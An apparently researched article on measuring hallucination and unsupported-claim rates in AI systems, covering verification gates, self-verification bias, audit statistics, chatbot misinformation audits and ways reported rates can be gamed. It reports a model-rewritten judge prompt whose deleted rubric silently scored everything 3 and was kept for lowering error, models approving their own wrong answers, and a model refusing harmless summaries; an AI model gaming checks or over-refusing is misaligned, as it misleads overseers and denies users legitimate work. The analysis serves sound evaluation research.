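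Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both mechanisms. The figures for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o don't support this, since the instruction alone had already reached zero and adding the gate changed none of the overall results. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the gate reduced the failures from three to two. The experiment better supports changing the generator's behaviour. If each model wrote roughly the same drafts with and without the gate, the gate let through about half or more of the bad ones (10 of 19, 9 of 15 and 12 of 25), while the instruction prevented nearly all of them.

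A second test is more favourable to the gate. Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions from TruthfulQA with no context and counted any answer as a failure. With the instruction, GPT-3.5-turbo deferred on only 62. The gate blocked all 100 of its answers and at least 98 of each other model's. A gate can therefore protect users when a weak model ignores its instructions. But overlap is always zero when there is no context, which brings every answer closer to being blocked. The test also had no answerable questions, so it couldn't show whether the gate was too strict.

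Both tests used old models, and the main one had only ten questions per condition. The gate failed on seven of ten such conflicts, so its true failure rate on them could be from about 35% to 93%. The instruction caused one wrong deferral in ten, so its true over-deferral rate could be below 1% or as high as 45%. The combined system also made about 22 model calls per question, which an operator might accept for medical advice but probably not for casual conversation.

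### Gates that share the generator's errors

Two of the three scores in Hintsanen's gate come from asking the generator again. These two scores catch a model that guesses differently each time, but not one that always makes the same mistake.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, study *self-consistent errors*, which are wrong answers that a model repeats when sampled again. They took each model's most likely answer to a factual question and drew 15 more at random. They counted an error as self-consistent if the most likely answer was wrong and all 16 answers had the same meaning. They then tested a standard detector that scores an answer by how much the samples differ in meaning. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is close to guessing or worse. This result nearly follows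 from the definition, because the samples for a self-consistent error always agree, while the samples for a right answer sometimes differ.

Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As generators improve, a gate of this kind may therefore miss a growing proportion of their errors.

A different model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues made use of this difference by training a detector on a second model's internal activations as it read the generator's answer. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, adding Llama 3.1 70B raised the detector's AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879. The larger Qwen2.5-72B, from the generator's own family, raised it to 0.869,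 while two 3-billion-parameter models added much less. The second model's size therefore mattered at least as much as its family. A small model from another company may make different mistakes from the generator but still be too weak to recognise the generator's errors.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published experiment to a real swap. The researchers tested six open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. When judging their own answers, the models accepted an average of 71.0% of the wrong ones. The researchers then had every model judge the same saved set of wrong answers from all six models, without being told which model had written each one.

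All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's errors were. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. If a model accepted half of the other models' errors, it would accept about 70% to 90% of its own. A gate that has the generator check its own drafts would therefore let through more bad drafts than the generator's results on other models' errors suggest.

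Hiding the draft didn't solve the problem, because when the models answered again without seeing it, they repeated the error, or gave a compatible one, in 79.0% of cases. Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. The model identifies a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and only then decides which one the detail supports. This reduced false acceptances by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that judged the question without seeing the draft. An expenses gate could similarly check how many days the current policy allows, instead of whether "12 June" is right.

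Their work also shows how a repair loop can mix the generator's errors with the verifier's. Over five rounds, the generator received the verifier's verdict and explanation and could revise its answer. Depending on the data set, 66.9% to 96.0% of the answers that started wrong ended wrong and accepted, and only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected. In such a loop, the generator keeps a bad draft partly because the verifier approved it. The models were fairly small and the images difficult, so the rates may not apply to text.

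### One gate over three generators

An operator who looks only at the share of claims that pass can misjudge the generator, even when the gate is fixed. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) tested a system in which an optimisation program chooses credit cards for a customer and a language model explains the choice. The model must list the evidence, names and numbers behind each claim. Four fixed checks test whether the cited evidence exists, whether the names and numbers appear in the program's output, and whether each type of claim cites the required type of evidence. Users receive only the claims that pass all four.

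The same gate checked three models on 150 cases each. The table also includes GPT-4o-mini with only a short summary of the program's result. The repair pass returned failed claims to the model with the reasons they failed.

| Generator and input | Claims that passed | Verified claims per case | Claims that passed after repair | Verified claims per case after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, summary only | 26.1% | 1.29 | 25.6% | 1.31 |
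| GPT-4o-mini, full evidence | 19.7% | 1.60 | 28.0% | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full evidence | 40.1% | 4.29 | 41.3% | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full evidence | 52.1% | 7.15 | 54.3% | 6.67 |

Before repair, GPT-4o-mini had a higher pass rate with the summary than with the full evidence, but users received more verified claims when the model had the full evidence. The model made about five claims per case from the summary and eight from the full evidence. The full evidence led to more correct claims and more incorrect ones, and the gate removed the incorrect ones. An engineer who looked only at the pass rate would conclude that the full evidence had made the model worse.

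Repair had the opposite effect for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A slightly larger share of its claims passed, but users received about half a claim less per case. Gupta notes that filtering doesn't improve the generator, which still produces fabricated claims that users don't see. As with OpenAI's error rates, readers need to know the number of sound claims as well as the share.

Some failures that are counted against the generator in the pass rate were the gate's errors. Three people checked 25 claims, 15 of which the gate had rejected. All three accepted four of the rejected claims, which the gate had rejected mainly because it treated "2400.0" and "2400.00" as different numbers. All three also rejected a claim that the gate had passed. The model had listed no names or numbers for that claim, so the gate had nothing to check.

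Gupta's logs also have a small gap that can hide the cause of an error. The program discarded claims that were too badly formatted to read and didn't save the original text, so nobody can now tell how many it dropped. Those claims aren't counted as failures of either the generator or the gate.

### Wrong answers from models that favour the right one

A generator selects among possible answers as it writes. A language model assigns a probability to each *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the system picks one. The division between generator and gate leaves out this selection, because it assumes that the generator produces a draft and something else decides whether to release it.

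Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked at token probabilities when models answered short factual questions wrongly. In one example, the right answer was St Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a total probability of about 50% to tokens that could begin an accepted name for it, but split this between "Saint", "St" and other forms. The most likely token was "Mos", at 31%, so the model began a wrong answer with it.

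Across nine instruction-tuned models, 16% to 47% of wrong answers were cases where the model gave at least 20% probability to tokens that could begin the right answer. The share rose with model size in both model families. Yeom and colleagues call these cases *commitment failures*, because the model had the right answer available but committed to a wrong one.

An engineer could attribute the St Basil's error to a bad draft from the generator, or to a selection step that chose the wrong answer when the generator also had a good one. The second description treats token selection as a kind of gate inside the generator. It also suggests improving selection, which might produce the right answer, whereas an outside gate could only withhold the wrong one.

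The larger figures probably overstate how often the right answer was available to the model. In about four-fifths of commitment failures, the first token fitted the right answer but the rest of the answer was wrong, for instance "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability on "Adam" may have had nothing to do with the economist. The clearer cases, in which the first token didn't fit the right answer, made up only 2.9% to 10.2% of all wrong answers. The measure also requires knowing the right answer, so an operator can't use it as a gate.

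It isn't clear whether a model's internal signals could warn a gate before such an error. Ruddell reports no warning in two of the three small models he could evaluate (*Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, 2026). This is weak evidence because he tested so few models and has not published his detector's formulas.

### Tests that would separate the causes

The simplest test is to grade logged drafts. A grader would find 160 unlicensed drafts from assistant A and 240 from assistant B, and could calculate each assistant's escape rate. She still wouldn't know whether B's gate was better or had just received easier drafts.

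Running each gate on both sets of saved drafts would show which gate is tighter. If B's gate let through about 34 of A's unlicensed drafts, it would be the tighter one, and if it let through 48, the two would be about equal. Users would see none of these results, so the operator could run the test on serious questions too. In a system with a repair loop, the gate's comments change what the generator writes next, so the operator would have to run each complete pair of generator and gate from the start instead of using saved drafts.

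Planted cases can test one component at a time. To test the gate, an engineer can change "13 May" to "12 June" in a sound draft and check whether the gate blocks it. She should also submit unaltered sound drafts to measure how many the gate blocks by mistake. To test the generator, she can remove the relevant policy from the search results and check whether the generator's draft defers, before the gate checks it. Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, so the operator should also reuse bad drafts that graders have found in its logs.

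None of these tests shows what would have happened if users had received the blocked drafts. For harmless questions, such as which meeting rooms have a projector, the operator could release a random 5% of the blocked drafts and see whether users noticed the errors or found the answers useful. Each released draft would represent 20 blocked ones. Random release would also give every such draft some chance of reaching an outsider, whereas a fixed rule would give them none. The outsider would need to know which answers came from this sample to avoid mixing them with drafts that the gate had approved.

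For a question about an expenses deadline or a drug dose, the operator should send the random sample to an auditor instead of the user. The operator can't safely assume that results from questions about meeting rooms apply to these questions, because the generator may make different mistakes on harder questions and the gate may miss more of them.

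## Whether the rates can be measured reliably in live use

An operator that stores its drafts and answers can estimate its unlicensed-release rate by checking a random sample. Supporters of live audits point out that the questions are real, so nobody has to guess what users might ask. Outsiders can run similar checks on public products. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who studied Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. They found that the sources cited in the summaries did not support about one in nine factual claims.

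Sceptics think a rate like this mostly reflects the auditor's choices. Google replied that an overview can draw on several pages and on related searches run in the background. An auditor who accepts support only from the cited sources may therefore report a higher rate than one who accepts anything the system retrieved. Auditors also choose which questions to sample, how to split answers into claims and who grades them.

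An auditor who samples 500 of 50,000 answers can calculate how far the sample might differ from the full set, but she can't calculate which standard to apply. In several published audits, changing what the auditors counted would alter the result more than sampling error would.

### From a log to a rate

For the expenses assistant, an audit could follow these steps:

1. Before reading any answers, the auditor writes down the standard of support (a passage from the policy now in force), the unit (answers or claims) and the denominator (released answers that make at least one claim).
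2. She draws one random sample from the released answers and another from the drafts the gate blocked, since released answers alone can't show whether the generator or the gate caused an error. If she samples 1% of the first group and 20% of the second, each item stands for 100 in the first and 5 in the second.
3. Graders label each item without knowing whether the gate released it or how anyone else labelled it.
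4. Experts label a few hundred of the same items, and the auditor uses their labels to correct for the graders' errors.
5. She publishes the counts, the corrected rate with an interval, and the deferral rate.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5 to grade whether sentences asserted a false claim. One of the researchers labelled 120 of the sentences without seeing the model's grades and agreed with it on 86.7%. The same person then reviewed the 16 disagreements with both labels visible and changed nine of their own labels, eight of them to match the model's grade, which raised agreement to 93.3%.

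A second person, who labelled the sentences blind, agreed with the grading model on 87.5% of them and with the first person's original labels on 95.8%. The model had looked more accurate in the review than it did against either person's independent labels. Li and colleagues published both sets of figures and treat the blind ones as the validation.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose a grader catches a share *s* of unlicensed answers and clears a share *c* of licensed ones. If the true unlicensed rate is *r*, the share of answers it flags is

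f = r × s + (1 − r) × (1 − c).

Solving for *r* gives

r = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

A grader that catches 80% of unlicensed answers and clears 95% of licensed ones might flag 8% of a sample. The corrected rate of unlicensed answers is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%, which is half of what the operator would report without the correction. In 1,000 answers, 40 would be unlicensed, and the grader would catch 32 of them. It would also wrongly flag 48 of the 960 licensed answers, for a total of 80 flags.

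The correction is sensitive to *c* when unlicensed answers are rare. If the auditor's 95% comes from the grader clearing 190 of 200 licensed answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 97%. At 97%, the formula gives a rate of 6.5%. At 91%, it gives a negative number, because false alarms alone would account for all the flags. The corrected 4% is a better estimate than 8%, but the interval around it would run from zero to more than 6%, even before the auditor allows for chance in the main sample. She can narrow the interval by having experts label more licensed answers.

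The formula also assumes that the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on live answers as on the ones the experts labelled, so a change of model or policy would require new expert labels.

Under the bound Shen uses to certify thresholds, an auditor who finds no unlicensed answers in a random sample of 300 can be 95% confident only that the rate is at most about 1%. For an assistant that gives 50,000 answers a month, that could still mean about 500 unlicensed answers. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers with no unlicensed ones. If the grader misses a fifth of the unlicensed answers, the limit for 300 answers without a flag rises to 1.25%.

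### Checking only the flagged answers

Experts are expensive, so an operator may ask them to check only the answers that an automatic grader flagged. This causes *verification bias*. In the sample of 1,000, the experts would confirm 32 of the 80 flags, and the operator would report a rate of 3.2%. The grader would seem to have caught every unlicensed answer, because nobody checked the other 920 answers, which include eight unlicensed ones. A worse grader would make the system look better, since one that caught only 40% of unlicensed answers would lead the operator to report 1.6%.

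The remedy is to check some unflagged answers as well. If experts read 200 of the 920 and find two that are unlicensed, each represents 4.6 answers, so the grader missed about nine. This estimate is rough. If eight of the 920 were unlicensed, a sample of 200 would miss all of them about one time in seven.

FACTWASH (Kwon, 2026) is a program that compares a stored memory with its source and flags memories that have lost a hedge, an attribution or another detail that made the claim checkable. Kwon had a model extract 1,415 memories from business emails, and FACTWASH flagged 406 of them. He then labelled 101 memories from both the flagged and unflagged groups, in mixed order and without seeing which group each came from.

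Only 34% of the flagged memories were bad, meaning they would mislead a later reader. Kwon attributes this mostly to the base rate. Of the 29 memories he labelled bad, 27 contained wrong, invented or inferred claims, and two had lost a hedge or similar detail. People rarely pass on rumours in business email, so a dropped hedge seldom matters there. In conversations written to contain hearsay, 11 of 20 bad memories had lost such a detail.

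When unlicensed answers are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the answers it flags. The grader that catches 80% of unlicensed answers and clears 95% of the rest is right about 91% of its flags if 40% of answers are unlicensed, 40% if 4% are, and 14% if 1% are. A vendor that tests a detector on a set full of errors can therefore accurately report a precision much higher than customers will get if errors are rarer in live use.

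Kwon's figures also suggest that a detector can flag about the right share of memories but be poor at identifying the bad ones. If about half of the 94 usable labels came from each group, roughly 28% of the unflagged memories were bad, and flagged memories were only slightly more likely to be bad. Yet the estimated share of bad memories overall would be about 29%, the same as the share that FACTWASH flagged. An operator that compared only these two shares would wrongly conclude that the detector worked well on email.

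Expert labels also contain errors. When Kwon relabelled 40 of the memories blind, he gave the same label to only 28, and he was stricter the second time. The 34% is a rough figure because it relies on one labeller whose labels were this inconsistent.

### Two grading rules for the same claims

The sceptics' best evidence comes from Li and colleagues' main experiment. A team of six agents received sources, some of them false, and proposed claims for a shared memory. A gate filtered the claims before they were stored, and another model then answered questions from the memory alone. When the memory held one false claim and no competing true one, that model repeated the false claim 97% to 99% of the time.

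The researchers compared two rules for counting the false claims that the agents proposed. *Provenance tracing* marks a claim false if the claim copies a false source word for word, cites one, or states that it relies on a false claim already in memory. *Assertion grading* marks a claim false if its sentence actually asserts the falsehood. The table gives the counts when the gate let everything through.

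| Model running the agents | False claims by assertion grading | False claims by provenance tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62 | 62 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81 | 87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 735 | 176 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 324 |

Tracing misses falsehoods restated without a named source, which were common among Llama's agents. It also counts citing a false source as a false claim, even when the agent hedges or comments on the source, as Claude's agents often did. Claude ranks worst of the four models under tracing and best under the other rule.

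The choice of rule also affects the results for a gate that stored a claim if a cited source supported it and nothing visible contradicted it. The gate stopped 54% of false claims from Llama's agents and 69% from Claude's under tracing, compared with 89% for Llama's and 33% for Claude's under assertion grading.

An auditor should choose the rule that fits the question, reading the sentences to find how often agents state falsehoods and tracing the sources to find where a falsehood came from. Some measures depend less on the rule. Li and colleagues counted how often the answering model read the memory while the memory held a false claim. For Llama, the count was 265 under one rule and 270 under the other. The counts are close because most of the extra false claims appeared in runs that already contained one.

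The choice of test cases is harder to defend because it affects the overall score. Another gate stored a claim only if it was fresh, came from an authoritative source and nothing contradicted it. With this gate, the answering model gave the true answer 90% of the time in two kinds of scenario and never in a third. The overall score was between 58% and 65%, depending on the model, but would have been different if the researchers had written a different mix of scenarios. A random sample of live questions avoids this problem because users determine the mix.

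An operator could test how much the remaining choices matter by giving two audit teams the same logs and written standard, but letting each choose its own graders and its own way of splitting answers into claims. If the teams reported rates of 4% and 5%, the sceptics' objection would matter little in practice. If they reported 4% and 12%, such figures would be too unreliable for comparing two companies.

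### The configuration that ships

An audit can also be accurate but test the wrong system. Apple's devices include a small language model that other companies can build into their apps. Apple's technical report gives results for a task-specific version that those companies can't use. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tests the general version available to them.

On 110 questions with a false premise, the model abstained 31% of the time and confidently invented an answer 69% of the time (95% interval 60% to 77%). It also refused to summarise 57 of 310 harmless texts (18%). Reporting the two faults separately is useful because making the model more cautious overall might reduce invented answers but increase refusals of harmless requests.

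Pandey and colleagues didn't test the private version on these questions, so the size of the gap between the two versions is unknown. They also didn't record which build of the model or operating system they used, so a developer can't tell whether the 69% applies to the version now on her customers' phones.

A developer can change the rates again by adding a gate. Pandey and colleagues tested one that drew five answers to each question and deferred if they disagreed too much. On 103 factual questions, confident wrong answers fell from 59 (57.3%) to 5 (4.9%), but the system answered only 28.2% of the questions, and right answers fell from 44 to about 24. An audit of the model alone would not show how risky or useful an app with this gate is.

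User complaints can't replace an audit of the finished product. A classifier using 15 features visible to users, such as length and hedging, barely separated the model's confident right answers from its confident wrong ones (AUROC 0.55, where 0.50 is chance). If users can't tell which answers are wrong, they will report few of them.

### Outside audits of chatbots

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly audits leading chatbots. It picks false claims that are spreading online and puts each one to every chatbot in three ways, as an innocent user would, as someone asking leading questions to support a belief would, and as someone who wants to produce propaganda would (*Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*). Graders record whether the response repeats the claim, debunks it or gives no answer.

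*AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reports that in June 2025, of 330 responses from 11 chatbots, 94 contained false information, 198 were debunks and 38 were non-responses. NewsGuard's 40% "fail rate" combines the false responses and the non-responses.

Reporting wrong answers and non-answers separately lets readers check what a headline leaves out. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gives the rates of false claims and non-responses for two audits. The other rows below are calculated from those rates.

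| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Fail rate (false claims and non-answers) | 49% | 35% |
| False claims among answers given | 26% | 35% |

Over a year, the share of chatbot responses containing false claims nearly doubled, while the fail rate, which also counts non-answers, fell by more than a quarter. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had given chatbots web access and made them answer more prompts, which made them more accurate on some prompts but led them to spread more falsehoods on others. If a debunk earns 1 point, a non-answer earns 0 and a false claim loses *L*, the chatbots improved over the year if *L* is below about 0.82 and got worse if it is above. Most people would probably set *L* higher than that for political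 falsehoods.

Grouping non-answers differently can have an even larger effect. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* summarises an earlier NewsGuard audit of 570 responses. The chatbots repeated a false narrative without a disclaimer in 152 responses and with one in 29, debunked it in 245, and refused to answer in 144. In the summary, refusals count as responses with no misinformation, so 32% of responses failed. Under NewsGuard's later fail rate, which includes refusals, 57% failed.

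The audits are also small. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a fail rate of 25%, down from 40% a month earlier. The June claims came from that month's news, and one claim could cause many failures. In June, six of the 11 chatbots said that flight data showed China sending military cargo planes to Iran. The rate may have fallen only because the July claims were easier to debunk.

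Rankings of individual chatbots are even less certain. Desmarais (2025) reported that in August 2025 Inflection's Pi made false claims in 57% of its answers and Perplexity in 47%. If each chatbot answered 30 prompts, as in June, Pi gave 17 answers with false claims and Perplexity gave 14. The 95% confidence intervals would be about 39% to 73% for Pi and 30% to 64% for Perplexity, so their order could easily be due to chance.

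More recently, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate of false claims at more than 28% in January 2026. In July, NPR and NewsGuard jointly tested the six most widely used chatbots in the US on 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, asking one neutral and one leading question about each. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. This doesn't show that chatbots have improved since January, because the July test left out the propaganda prompts and used fewer chatbots.

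NPR also counted muddled answers as failures. Meta AI, for example, presented an invented magazine report as real and didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't confirm the story. To compare chatbots with ordinary search results, NPR used a looser test that counted a response as a failure only if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. By that test, chatbots failed less often than search results, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

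Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use, and DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. NewsGuard maintains that its three approaches cover the range of real behaviour, but even if they do, they may not be equally common. Suppose a chatbot repeats a falsehood for 10% of neutral prompts, 25% of leading ones and 70% of those that ask for propaganda. An equal mix of the three gives a rate of 35%. If 90% of real prompts on these topics are neutral, 9% are leading and 1% ask for propaganda, the rate is about 12%.

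The wording and language of the prompts also affect the measured rates. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots whose accuracy on emerging news was fragile when prompts were imperfect. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reports fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, higher than in English.

Google's criticism is fair if someone reads these rates as the chance that an ordinary answer is false. It is less persuasive when the rates are used as intended, to learn how a model answers when a user asks about a story that propagandists have spread. A random sample of everyday questions would contain few such stories, so an auditor has to look for them deliberately.

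### Better rates without better answers

An operator that knows how an auditor calculates a rate can improve the rate without improving the system. The assistant that received 1,000 questions released 770 answers, 48 of which were unlicensed. Its operator could report several lower rates for the same drafts and the same gate.

| Change | Calculation | Unlicensed rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 / 770 | 6.2% |
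| Leave out the 200 low-evidence questions | 12 / 734 | 1.6% |
| Relabel 20 hedged but unsupported answers as deferrals | 28 / 750 | 3.7% |
| Add two obvious, supported claims to each answer and count claims | 48 / 2,310 | 2.1% |

Shortening answers also lowers the error rate when the auditor counts responses that contain an error, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to contain one. The shorter answers may suit users better or may leave out facts they needed, and the error rate is the same either way.

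Questions can also drop out of a test without anyone intending to mislead. After NPR gave Microsoft the queries on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. That probably protects users who type the same words, but anyone who repeats the test with those queries will record fewer failures, even if Bing's other summaries haven't changed. Auditors need questions the company hasn't seen, as well as old ones for comparison.

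A memory system can lower its flag rate by storing less, so Kwon's scoring tool reports three figures together: the share of checkable memories that FACTWASH flags, the share it can't match to a source, and the share of sources for which the system stored nothing. In one test, the memory product mem0 stored eight memories from ten pieces of hearsay, and FACTWASH flagged five of the eight (62%). If mem0 had stored nothing for those five, its flag rate would have been zero, but it would have stored memories from only three of the ten pieces.

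A broken grader can also improve a rate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language model judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. One rewrite deleted the rubric. The judge then produced text that the scoring program couldn't read, and the program silently recorded a 3 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the experts' average than the judge's real ratings had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the empty rubric.

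An audit program that treats unreadable grades as "licensed" would have the same fault. Auditors can guard against it by reporting unreadable grades separately and by mixing in answers whose correct labels they already know. They should also keep old answers and regrade them whenever the grader changes. If last year's answers score 6% with the old grader and 3% with the new one, a fall in the reported rate from 6% to 3% doesn't show that the model improved. Regrading could have explained why OpenAI's two published error rates for the same model differed so much.

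### Verification Coverage

Readers could judge these rates more easily if operators had to disclose how they check their systems. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard, *Verification Coverage*, for operators to publish next to capability scores. The standard applies to one use of a model, such as answering expenses questions, and has six components.

| Component | What the operator has to show |
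|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much real use falls within the approved purpose |
| Verifier strength | That someone or something can check the outputs |
| Monitoring maturity | A statistically valid plan to detect failures after release |
| Accountability clarity | A named party responsible for the system |
| Contestability | A way for affected people to get reasons and appeal |
| Revocation readiness | Set conditions for restricting or withdrawing the system |

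Each component scores 1 if it is present and well enough documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆).

An expenses assistant that meets every requirement except having a plan for its withdrawal would therefore score 0, and Konrad and colleagues would not authorise it for high-stakes use. They chose the minimum because an average would let an operator make up for a missing appeals process with extra testing. An institution may consider a system that scores 1 but doesn't have to approve it.

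Domain coverage would help expose one of the tricks above. An operator that removed the 200 low-evidence questions from its scope would have to disclose that a fifth of real use now fell outside it. The score is too coarse to show this, since someone has to decide what share of use must be covered to earn a 1. Konrad and colleagues respond to the criticism of false precision by requiring operators to publish all six results, but each result is still a yes or no.

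A more serious limitation is that the standard records whether an operator monitors failures, but not how many the operator finds. An assistant could score 1 on every component and still have an unlicensed-release rate of 30%. Verification Coverage would work best alongside a published rate, because it can help readers decide whether to believe that rate.

Existing laws require some of this monitoring and disclosure. Konrad and colleagues describe a US order requiring manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and a New York City law requiring a bias audit and a public summary for automated hiring tools. US credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but those duties have not yet taken effect. Of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration,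 only 62 (9.0%) had documents that included a prospective study for monitoring after release.

These duties cover crashes, hiring disparities, reasons for decisions and monitoring in general, but none requires an operator to publish how often a system's claims lack support or how often it defers. A law requiring such a rate would have to specify the standard of support, the denominator and how to count hedges and non-answers. Otherwise, the operator of the thousand-question assistant could publish 1.6% instead of 6.2% and still comply.
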